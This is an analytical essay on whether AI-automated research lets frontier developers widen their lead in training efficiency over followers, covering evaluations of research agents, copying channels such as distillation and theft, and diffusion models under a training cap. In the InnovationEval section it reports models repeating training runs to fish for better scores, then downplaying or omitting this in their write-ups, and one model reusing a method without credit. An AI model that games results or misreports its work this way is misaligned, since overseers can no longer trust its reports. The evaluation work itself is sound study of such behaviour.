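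*Large-Scale Pre-training No Longer Needs a Huge Team* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the start-up Mirendil used one researcher and a set of agents to pre-train a coding model from scratch in three and a half months, with less than $10 million of compute. The agents did over 99% of the coding, debugging and fault-finding. The researcher set the direction, checked results and stepped in at important decisions. On code from seven projects outside its training data, the model ranked second to Kimi K3 among the open models in Mirendil's comparison.

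The result is strong evidence that agents can replace most of the engineers in a pre-training team. It provides much less evidence about discovery, because the researcher directed the work. Mirendil concludes that compute, data and researchers' judgement will now be the main limits.

### Finding a new method

Epoch AI designed InnovationEval to test whether agents can make a discovery on their own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The agents had to invent a post-training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The paper introducing SDPO came out too recently for the two main test models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to have seen it in training. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

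Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the existing method, apparently by copying older techniques. It also slowed training considerably, and Owen and Bye reduced the figure to 15% after comparing results at equal training times. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. In its notes, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol omitted them from its own. Someone would have to check every such result before building on it, which reduces the time automation saves.

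Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper also fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing the method, without acknowledging its source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 did not match the original result even when Epoch AI supplied the paper. So the models had trouble implementing a difficult idea as well as thinking of one.

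InnovationEval is especially relevant to efficiency research because the agents had a clear score throughout. With a clear score, an agent can recognise an improvement, but it still has to think of one. However, the test covers only one discovery, and the comparison is demanding. People publish the methods that worked, so SDPO was selected from many attempts by many research groups, while each agent had a single project. Owen and Bye also think that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

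### Questions without a clear score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research that could not be scored automatically. In their "shadow evaluations", an agent works on the main question of an unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote that paper grade the result as they would a conference submission. One of the two papers was about how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The other was about how to detect that a tabular model's input data no longer resembles its training data.

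The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 to spend on AI models, plus separate GPU credits. They could search the web, start other agents and request reviews from several AI tools.

The agents did all of the engineering except for one software bug, which human helpers had to fix. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed some of their own colleagues beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

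The research itself was poor. The original researchers gave the papers 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to those the researchers first tried, but dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for AI models.

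AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to run better experiments or change their approach. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all of the same problems.

Two projects are a very small sample, the graders knew that AI had written the papers, and neither project was about training efficiency. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research of this kind and how much on improving scores on clear metrics. The results are most relevant to decisions such as which family of methods to investigate, how much evidence to demand and when to abandon an approach.

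### Choosing experiments

Agents do better when someone else chooses the question. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret results on eight unpublished problems typical of frontier AI research. A separate coding agent ran every experiment, so coding ability did not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 H100-hours and 120 hours of elapsed time. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each problem.

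The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts' scores with 2.3 times less experiment compute (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. If this carried over to a whole company, each chip would in effect do the work of 2.3 chips. With a weight of 0.45 on experiment compute, research would then move about 1.5 times as fast (1.1 to 1.9 across the confidence interval). Agents that choose experiments well could therefore partly make up for a shortage of chips.

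It is less clear how fast this ability is improving. Measured by compute saved, it has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Sherburn found no acceleration when measuring it by final scores, which still give a doubling time of about 14.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe these abilities as increasingly hard to measure.

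The results of TasteVal and the shadow evaluations are compatible. Sherburn supplied a fixed problem and a score, while the agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves what would count as a convincing answer. Opus 5.5 is also newer than Opus 4.8, so progress between the two models may explain some of the difference.

### How much efficiency research needs new ideas

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI cannot yet invent radically new ideas but may not need to. In his view, most progress comes from scaling up a working system, finding and fixing what breaks, and scaling it up again. Agents already do much of that work well.

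A training cap weakens Clark's argument because developers at the cap can no longer make their final training runs bigger. Their agents could still tune existing methods and improve the training data. But the largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured came from a new invention, the transformer. Kapoor and Narayanan expect agents to speed up narrow work such as improving efficiency, but they don't expect this to produce explosive progress.

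How long a leader could keep an advantage also depends on how much of its gain comes from tuning rather than invention, because a follower can repeat a search against a clear score more easily than it can rediscover a new idea. For now, new ideas come mainly from people, and adding chips does not give a leader more of those people.

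## How followers copy, and what slows them

A discovery adds to the leader's advantage only until followers have it too. A follower may obtain a working model, the method that produced it, or the know-how to use that method, such as which settings fail in large runs. Obtaining the model lets the follower catch up once. Methods and know-how do more to reduce the efficiency ratio because they also improve the follower's next model.

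### Published papers and open-weight models

Followers can read a published method on the day it appears, and openly shared methods can spread quickly. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) reports that contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun, who publish their code, cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 3 between June 2024 and May 2025. One of their inventions, an optimizer called Muon, later proved useful for training much larger models.

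However, a written description does not always contain enough know-how. Zhao and colleagues gave AI agents the code for one speedrun record and asked them to reproduce the next. The agents struggled even with detailed hints, such as pseudocode or a short paper describing the change. Those agents ran on models from early 2025, so current agents would probably do better. But Claude Fable 5 had similar trouble with the SDPO paper in Epoch AI's InnovationEval test.

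Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A follower who does so gets a finished capability at once and can see the network's design, though usually not the training data or the failed experiments. The follower can then train the model further. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under a licence that lets others modify it. In August it announced GLM-5.3, which has the same base model. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that "every gain comes from post-training". Other developers could have started from the same weights and tried something similar without paying for pre-training.

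The companies with the most capable models keep their best weights private, so open weights mostly help followers keep up with one another. Some followers hold models back too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Alibaba keeps its best models closed. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

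### Staff who change employer

Researchers who move to another company take know-how with them, including knowledge of what failed, which papers and weights rarely reveal. Their new employer can use that know-how as soon as they arrive. The evidence for this channel is mostly anecdotal. Epoch AI mentions researchers moving from OpenAI to Mistral, a French company with less compute, but also notes that people move in the other direction.

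Higher pay gives the leaders an advantage in hiring. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Researchers who change jobs therefore probably spread knowledge among the rich American companies faster than they spread it to China.

Automation could reduce how much followers learn by hiring researchers from the leaders. If agents run most of the experiments, more of the know-how will be in internal records and models, and a departing researcher will know a smaller share of it.

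### Independent rediscovery

Sometimes a follower can copy a result knowing little more than that it is possible. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small team of academics built a similar model, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. They knew the broad design of AlphaFold 2 but not its exact architecture or training methods. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%, and Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much training compute.

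Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, spread faster. OpenAI introduced the first ones in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, in January 2025. R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's o1 may have taken ten times as much, though that estimate is speculative. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the idea about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its rivals would have been further behind than the gaps between these dates.

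These cases are well known because the copying worked, so they probably make rediscovery look faster than it usually is. Some discoveries also never become visible from outside. Rivals can see what to aim for from a new reasoning model, but a better way to filter training data might show up only as a slightly higher score.

### Training on a leader's outputs

A follower can train its own model on a large number of answers from a leader's model, which is a loose form of distillation. In the strict form, the follower's model also learns from the probabilities that the leader's model assigns to each possible next word. Distillation transfers part of a capability but not the method that produced it. It can begin as soon as the leader gives customers access to a model.

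Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios. Even if these claims are true, they don't show how much the outputs helped.

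Better evidence comes from DeepSeek's experiments using its own model, R1, as the teacher for several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The table, from Epoch AI's essay, gives their scores. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each piece of text.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
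| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came fairly close to its teacher after training on a dataset of only about 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, one pass through this data takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly 1/5,000 of R1's training compute. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude. One pass through that much data would take a model of the same size about 2 × 10²² FLOP, still below the separate 10²³ limit on post-training in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. A cap on training compute would therefore do little by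 itself to prevent distillation.

It is unclear how much training compute distillation saves. On GPQA, distilled models performed as well as models pre-trained with several times as much compute, and on MATH they matched models pre-trained with orders of magnitude more. Epoch AI's essay tentatively concludes that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities. But distilled models often know fewer facts, and a developer that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task probably still has to do its own large-scale training by trial and error.

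According to the essay, smaller students also lose more ability. This matters less under a common cap, because the follower can train a student as large as the leader's model. The student would still be unlikely to surpass its teacher by imitation alone, so distillation is mainly a way to approach the leader's best released model.

### Theft

Theft can transfer a capability, a method or know-how, depending on what the thief takes. Stolen weights give the thief a complete capability at once, and the thief can run them as research agents, but they don't include instructions for training a better successor. Stolen code and research notes contain methods, though the thief may lack the experience to use them well.

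A single theft could erase years of advantage, but the frequency of theft is hard to estimate because victims may not notice it or may keep quiet. Any forecast of a growing lead therefore assumes that the leader's security holds.

### How far behind followers are

Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index to measure how far some models lag behind others. Open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in early 2026 (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was three months. Epoch AI also calculates that Chinese models, some of them closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

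Government evaluators have found similar or longer lags. CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models on cybersecurity tasks. It found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later figure of six to seven months.

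| Followers compared with the leading models | Abilities tested | Period | Time lag (months) | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | General | January to May 2026 | 4 | Edwards and Emberson |
| Chinese models | General | Since 2023 | 7 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | April 2026 | 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General | June 2026 | 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | June 2026 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
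| GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

The gap may soon widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese developers could lag by up to nine months as they face export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro appeared only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance and included some that are not public. V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, but on a private software test it scored only 44% to Opus's 60%. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, also estimated a longer lag on private tests (eight to ten months) than on public ones (four to six).

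Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, is another example. On Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 significantly below the newest leading models in cybersecurity.

A model can also be many months behind another and score almost as well, because a test can no longer distinguish two models once both score near the top. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart.

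Even a correct time lag does not measure how long the follower needs to catch up. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score by November 2025, so the time lag was about five months. But GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 159.4, which is 7.8 points higher. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace gaining 7.8 points would take nearly seven months. yaroslavvb (2026) makes the same distinction in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model was already well ahead of both.

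### Why a lag in models is not a lag in methods

Under a training cap, the lead that matters is the lead in methods, and released models measure it badly. Several things make the follower's methods look better than they are:

- The leader may already be using better models that it has not released, as METR found at Anthropic.
- Followers may tune their models to public benchmarks.
- Distillation raises a follower's scores without teaching it the leader's methods. If the leader cut off access, the follower's next model could be disappointing.

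Other things make the follower's methods look worse than they are, mainly that followers usually train with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0, with about an eleventh of the training compute by these estimates.

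Taken literally, these figures suggest that Moonshot's methods were more efficient than OpenAI's. If OpenAI's efficiency grew 3 to 10 times a year, it would have grown only 1.7 to 3 times between the two releases, far less than elevenfold. But the compute estimate for GPT-5 could be badly wrong, and the figure for Kimi K2.5 would not include the training of any model whose outputs Moonshot used.

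It is fairer to compare two models with similar training compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are open-weight models released within two weeks of each other in the summer of 2025, and each took a little under 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-235B scored 145.8 and gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. OpenAI also had good reason to keep its best methods out of a model that anyone could study.

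Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, provide broader evidence from 809 models released between late 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, came from training compute, progress shared by all developers, and advantages particular to one developer. For the highest-scoring models, training compute accounted for 80% to 90% of the score. Equal training compute would therefore have removed most of the difference in scores.

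Shared progress raised efficiency 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, which suggests that a lot of knowledge spread or that many developers made the same discoveries. But developers also differed in efficiency. The paper estimates that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Microsoft's figure probably owes much to its small Phi models, which were trained on large amounts of text generated by other models, so it may reflect the quality of those other models more than a lead in training methods.

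Mertens and colleagues also found that, after allowing for release date, the same developer's more efficient models (at the 90th percentile) got 41 times as much from their compute as its less efficient ones (at the 10th). Comparisons between single models, such as Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5, are therefore weak evidence about their developers.

The published lags probably overstate how far the best followers' methods trail the methods used in the leaders' *released* models, because the lags also reflect a very large difference in training compute. The lag behind the leaders' internal methods could be much longer, but outsiders cannot measure it.

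### What automation does to copying

Research agents help followers as well as leaders. Axios reported that GLM-5.2, when it came out, rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent at roughly half the running cost. A follower could download GLM-5.2 or rent one of the leading closed models.

Agents are also better suited to copying than to inventing, because a published result gives them a clear target and most of the remaining work is engineering. This helps a follower with few experienced staff. The failures with SDPO and the speedrun records show that agents cannot yet reproduce every method, but each improvement in released agents should make copying faster.

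The leader can limit this benefit by keeping its best agents to itself. Suppose its internal model multiplies the useful work of its research staff by 10, while the best model a follower can rent multiplies it by 4. With the earlier weight of 0.55 on labour, the leader would improve its methods about 1.7 times as fast as the follower, even if they had equal staff and equal experiment compute. If the leader released the internal model, that advantage would disappear. Holding the model back costs the leader sales but also prevents rivals from distilling it.

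Leaders think they have secrets worth keeping. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's report on its research because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing sensitive information. If chips were all that held rivals back, Anthropic would have had little to fear from publication.

The redactions are evidence that Anthropic believes the information would help rivals, but nobody outside the company can check whether a rival would gain days or years from it. Anthropic might also redact information for ordinary commercial reasons. Still, the redactions covered much of the evidence about how AI was speeding up research, so followers may find it harder to copy how a leader uses its agents than to copy any single training method.

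### Whether followers with less compute can keep up

*Keeping up with the GPTs*, an essay from Epoch AI, considers developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. It concludes that they probably cannot make up for the whole difference by inventing or copying methods, or by distilling the leaders' models. A difference of that size is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined.

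DeepSeek is the best example of what followers can achieve. Its multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses the record of earlier text that a model keeps in memory, which makes the model cheaper to run. Its group relative policy optimization (GRPO) improves a model by comparing several of its answers to the same question, so developers don't need to train a second model to judge them. A shortage of chips gives developers a strong reason to look for such savings. It may also make them more willing to take risks, since they lose much less from a failed training run than a leader with huge runs does.

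According to the essay, leaders will probably still invent more. They can run more experiments, pay for the best researchers and gain more from methods that work best at scale. OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first transformer needed little compute, and the companies' money and talent may explain their discoveries.

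A training cap would change several of these arguments. Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP and the leader has 100,000 H100s to the follower's 10,000. Running its chips at 40% of full speed, the follower could complete a training run at the cap in about a month. It could then match the leader's model with equally efficient methods, whereas without the cap it would need methods ten times as efficient.

Copying would therefore become more powerful. Epoch AI correctly objects that leaders can copy followers too, so an exchange of methods would leave a tenfold difference in compute unchanged. But the same exchange would eliminate a difference in methods if each side learned everything the other knew. In practice, leaders can adopt MLA and GRPO because DeepSeek publishes its main innovations, but followers have to guess at the many methods that leaders keep secret.

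The leader would still have an advantage in making discoveries, and automation would increase it. By the earlier rough estimates, a developer with ten times a follower's compute would improve its methods about 2.7 times as fast as the follower with human researchers and 6 times as fast with automated ones. The follower would also lose its advantage in taking risks, because a failed run at the cap would occupy the leader's chips for three days and the follower's for a month.

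Copying also requires experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can study the leaders' products and published research. A follower with a tenth of a leader's experiment compute would therefore test both copied and new ideas more slowly.

If the leader's efficiency grew sixfold a year and both sides used human researchers, a follower that relied on its own discoveries would improve about 1.9-fold a year, so the leader's efficiency advantage would grow about 3-fold. If both sides used automated research and the leader still improved sixfold, the follower would improve about 1.3-fold and the advantage would grow about 4.5-fold. A several-fold gain from distillation could offset roughly one year of that growth. To keep up after that, the follower would need a similar gain from each new generation of the leader's models,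 which the leader could decide not to release.

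## When a lead grows: discovery speed against copying speed

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that frontier AI companies expect an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself" once their models help to build the next ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that this process could secure America's lead over China. Parker Whitfill considers that far from obvious (*Parker Whitfill's quick takes*).

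RAND, an American research organisation, describes a similar disagreement about artificial general intelligence. One view is that rivals invest and imitate, so an early advantage erodes, and only how fast is uncertain. The other is that the leader could entrench its position permanently.

A lead compounds if it keeps growing without limit. It can instead rise to a higher level and stay there. These outcomes look much the same for the first year or two, and telling them apart requires a careful definition of a lead.

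### Three measures of a lead

Suppose a follower is always exactly 12 months behind, and the leader's efficiency grows threefold a year. The follower's methods today are the leader's methods of a year ago, so the efficiency ratio is 3. In general,

efficiency ratio = (growth in efficiency per year)^(time lag in years)

Now the leader doubles its pace. Its efficiency triples every six months, which is ninefold growth a year. The follower is still copying discoveries from the slower period, so the ratio climbs to 5.2 after six months and 9 after twelve. After that, the follower is copying discoveries made at the faster pace, and the ratio stays at 9. The time lag remains 12 months throughout. Anyone tracking the ratio during the first year would see it rise every month and might wrongly conclude that the lead was compounding.

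The time lag can also shrink while the follower stays just as far behind in efficiency. If both developers progress twice as fast and the efficiency ratio between them stays at 3, the lag falls from 12 months to six.

The third measure is useful capability, or how much more the leader's models can do. Scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rise roughly with the logarithm of compute (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*). A ratio of 9 therefore produces twice the score gap of a ratio of 3, because 9 is 3 squared.

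The top score on the index has been rising by 14 points a year. If effective compute grew between 15-fold and 50-fold a year over that period (fivefold from larger training runs and the rest from better methods), a ratio of 3 corresponds to roughly 4 to 6 points and a ratio of 9 to roughly 8 to 11.

### A follower that copies part of the gap

A fixed lag is a crude assumption, because it gives the follower no research of its own. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a better one. Gan, an economist, studies how long two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause frontier AI development. In the model, the follower advances in two ways:

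follower's speed = own research + δ × gap

The diffusion rate, δ, is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. In Gan's full model the follower's own research speeds up as its chips and models improve. The simpler version holds both developers' speeds constant. If the leader moves at speed ν, the follower's own research moves at speed a, and the gap is G, then

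monthly change in the gap = ν − a − δG

When the gap is small, the follower has little to copy and falls further behind. When the gap is large, copying outweighs the leader's faster research and the gap shrinks. It settles where the two effects balance:

G* = (ν − a)/δ

If the follower's own research is faster than the leader's, G* is negative and the follower eventually overtakes.

Gan sets δ at 10.6% a month, which makes copying the source of 81% of the follower's initial progress. Gan derived both figures from two assumptions, not from measurements: the follower starts six months behind, and it would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. Both assumptions come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Catching up takes longer than the initial lag because the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, so it must rely mostly on its own research towards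 the end.

The results are sensitive to these assumptions. In the constant-speed version, a follower that needs 12 months to catch up gets 94% of its progress from copying if it starts four months behind, but only 58% if it starts eight months behind.

Gan's model also describes a different kind of agreement, a pause in which the leader stops its capability research while both countries' stocks of chips keep growing. Under a training cap, nobody has to stop research. The gap in the model is measured on a capability index that runs from the automation of machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The same form of equation can be applied to a gap in training methods, but Gan's numbers are only a starting point.

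### The equation applied to training efficiency

G is the natural logarithm of the efficiency ratio. Suppose the leader's efficiency grows threefold a year, so ν is 0.0916 a month. Suppose also that a is 0.04, so the follower's own research would raise its efficiency about 1.6-fold a year. With δ rounded to 0.10, G settles at 0.52, which is an efficiency ratio of about 1.7.

At that point both developers improve threefold a year, and more than half of the follower's progress comes from copying. The table shows where the ratio would settle if the speeds or the diffusion rate changed. The last column shows how long the follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped improving.

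| Change | Efficiency ratio | Time lag (months) | Months to catch a stopped leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 5.6 | 8 |
| Leader doubles its speed | 4.2 | 7.8 | 15 |
| Both double their own speeds | 2.8 | 5.6 | 8 |
| Leader doubles its speed and secrecy halves δ | 17.5 | 15.6 | 30 |
| Both double their own speeds and δ doubles | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4 |

When only the leader doubles its speed, the ratio rises a good deal but the lag increases by only about two months, because a faster leader also gives the follower more to copy. With constant speeds, the lag cannot exceed 1/δ, which is 10 months here, however fast the leader's research is. To get further ahead than that, the leader has to make copying slower.

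Secrecy also strongly affects the ratio. Halving δ doubles the ratio's logarithm and so squares the ratio, raising it from 4.2 to 17.5. Without any speedup, halving δ would raise the ratio from 1.7 to 2.8.

In the last row of the table, automation doubles the follower's copying rate along with everyone's own research. The efficiency ratio then returns to 1.7, and the lag is half as long as at the start. This case matters because research agents may be better at copying than at inventing. Whether automation widens the lead in methods therefore depends on whether it speeds up discovery or copying more, and for whom.

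These changes take years to have their full effect. Half the distance to the new resting point remains after seven months if δ is 0.10, and after 14 months if it is 0.05. In the secrecy case, the ratio would be about 4.8 after one year, 8.6 after two and 12 after three. For most of the period a treaty might cover, the lead would appear to compound, and the fact that it eventually levels off would matter little to a follower in year three.

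The starting case implies a lag of 5.6 months, within the four to eight months that evaluators have found between released models. This agreement is weak support for the numbers, because Gan chose the diffusion rate partly to fit a six-month lag, and the observed lags also reflect unequal training compute.

The least secure assumption is that the follower closes a share of the *logarithm* of the ratio. If the leader's efficiency is 10 and the follower's is 1, closing a tenth of the logarithmic gap lifts the follower to 1.26 in a month, while closing a tenth of the plain difference lifts it to 1.9. Under the plain-difference rule, copying helps the follower much more as the lead grows, and the first four rows of the table would have ratios of about 1.5, 2.4, 2.0 and 3.9.

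The logarithmic rule seems closer to how methods spread, because each method multiplies efficiency by some factor and followers tend to learn methods one at a time. But a follower that hired a whole team or stole a complete set of training code might close most of a large gap at once. Nobody has measured which rule fits better, and the difference between 17.5 and 3.9 is large enough to change the answer to whether automated research would widen the leaders' advantage.

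### When the leader keeps speeding up

The ratio always settles when the speeds are constant, but a lasting feedback loop would make the leader's speed, ν, grow. Suppose ν doubles every year, starting from threefold growth in efficiency, while δ stays at 0.10.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's pace (gain per year at that moment) | 3-fold | 9-fold | 81-fold | 6,561-fold |
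| Efficiency ratio if only the leader speeds up | 1.7 | 2.4 | 7.0 | 70 |
| Time lag in that case (months) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| Efficiency ratio if the follower's own research speeds up equally | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 14 |

The gap now grows without limit, because the leader moves the resting point away faster than the follower can approach it. After a while, the logarithm of the ratio doubles every year. Yet the time lag barely changes and would never reach eight months. A government that tracked only the lag would see almost no change while the follower's methods fell from 60% of the leader's efficiency to less than 2%.

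If the follower automates its own research at the same rate as the leader, it still falls further behind. Both research speeds double every year, so the difference between them does too. In this model, the ratio grows without limit whenever (ν − a)/δ does, but it stays bounded if copying speeds up as fast as the leader's research.

For a faster scenario, Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for r, the return to research effort, in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 18 months. If ν rose smoothly by that amount, the ratio would go from 1.7 to about 40, or to 10 if the follower's own research accelerated equally. In the first case, the final time lag would still be less than six months.

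If the leader's pace of progress doubled every year, its efficiency would rise about 66,000-fold in three years, though progress that large might hit physical or mathematical limits. Such a limit would end the lead, because the follower could keep improving after the leader had stopped.

Some evidence bears on whether the leader's speed would keep rising by itself. Cunningham and colleagues call progress self-sustaining if it accelerates with no growth in human staff, chips or other outside inputs. By their calculation, this requires each extra point on the Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, which is below the threshold, though they think the figure has been rising. The estimate relies on self-reports of how much AI helps engineers, and such reports have proved hard to interpret at Anthropic.

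Acceleration could also be real but temporary. In one of the paper's examples, training involves two processes, and agents can improve only one of them. If each process initially uses half the compute, even eliminating that process's compute use only doubles efficiency. Similarly, low-level chip code that already runs at 50% of the hardware's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. A leader that automates this kind of work first gets a burst of progress, but a follower gets the same burst when it automates the work later.

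But the leader can speed up without a self-sustaining software loop. Better models bring in revenue, which buys chips for more research. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in a fuller version of their model. A training cap would not block this loop. It compounds more slowly than a software loop and depends less on uncertain estimates of r. It requires only that the leader's revenue keeps growing faster than the follower's, and that the extra money buys research the follower cannot match or copy.

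### Diminishing returns without copying

Ideas also get harder to find, which holds the leader back more than the follower. To isolate this effect, suppose that no copying takes place and that

growth rate of A = constant × R × A^(−η)

Here A is a developer's algorithmic efficiency, R is its research inputs, and η measures how quickly progress slows as methods improve. The leader's input advantage, q, is how many times as fast as the other developer it would progress if both had the same methods.

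As the leader pulls ahead, the follower has easier discoveries in front of it. With an efficiency ratio of X, this makes the follower's progress faster by a factor of X^η. The ratio stops growing when that factor equals q, so it tends towards

q^(1/η)

This is finite whenever η is above zero, but it can be enormous. The table gives the ratio for an input advantage of 2, assuming both developers start level and the leader's efficiency initially grows threefold a year.

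| η | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.38 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.70 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.15 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 12 | About 100 |
| 0 | 1.7 | 16 | 243 | None |

Automation itself lowers η. With human researchers, η equals β from the research growth model, because better training methods do not add research labour. With fully automated research they do, and η falls to β − a·s, where a is now the weight on labour. With a β of 0.7 and the earlier weight of 0.55, automation cuts η from 0.70 to 0.15. The limit on the lead rises from 2.7 to about 100, even though the leader's input advantage is the same and the feedback is still too weak to speed progress up. η would fall below zero only with the stronger feedback described earlier, and a head start would then grow even between developers with equal inputs.

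If β is 1.38, the value implied by the slow historical gains in small training runs, automation matters much less. It reduces η to 0.83, and the limit rises only from 1.7 to 2.3.

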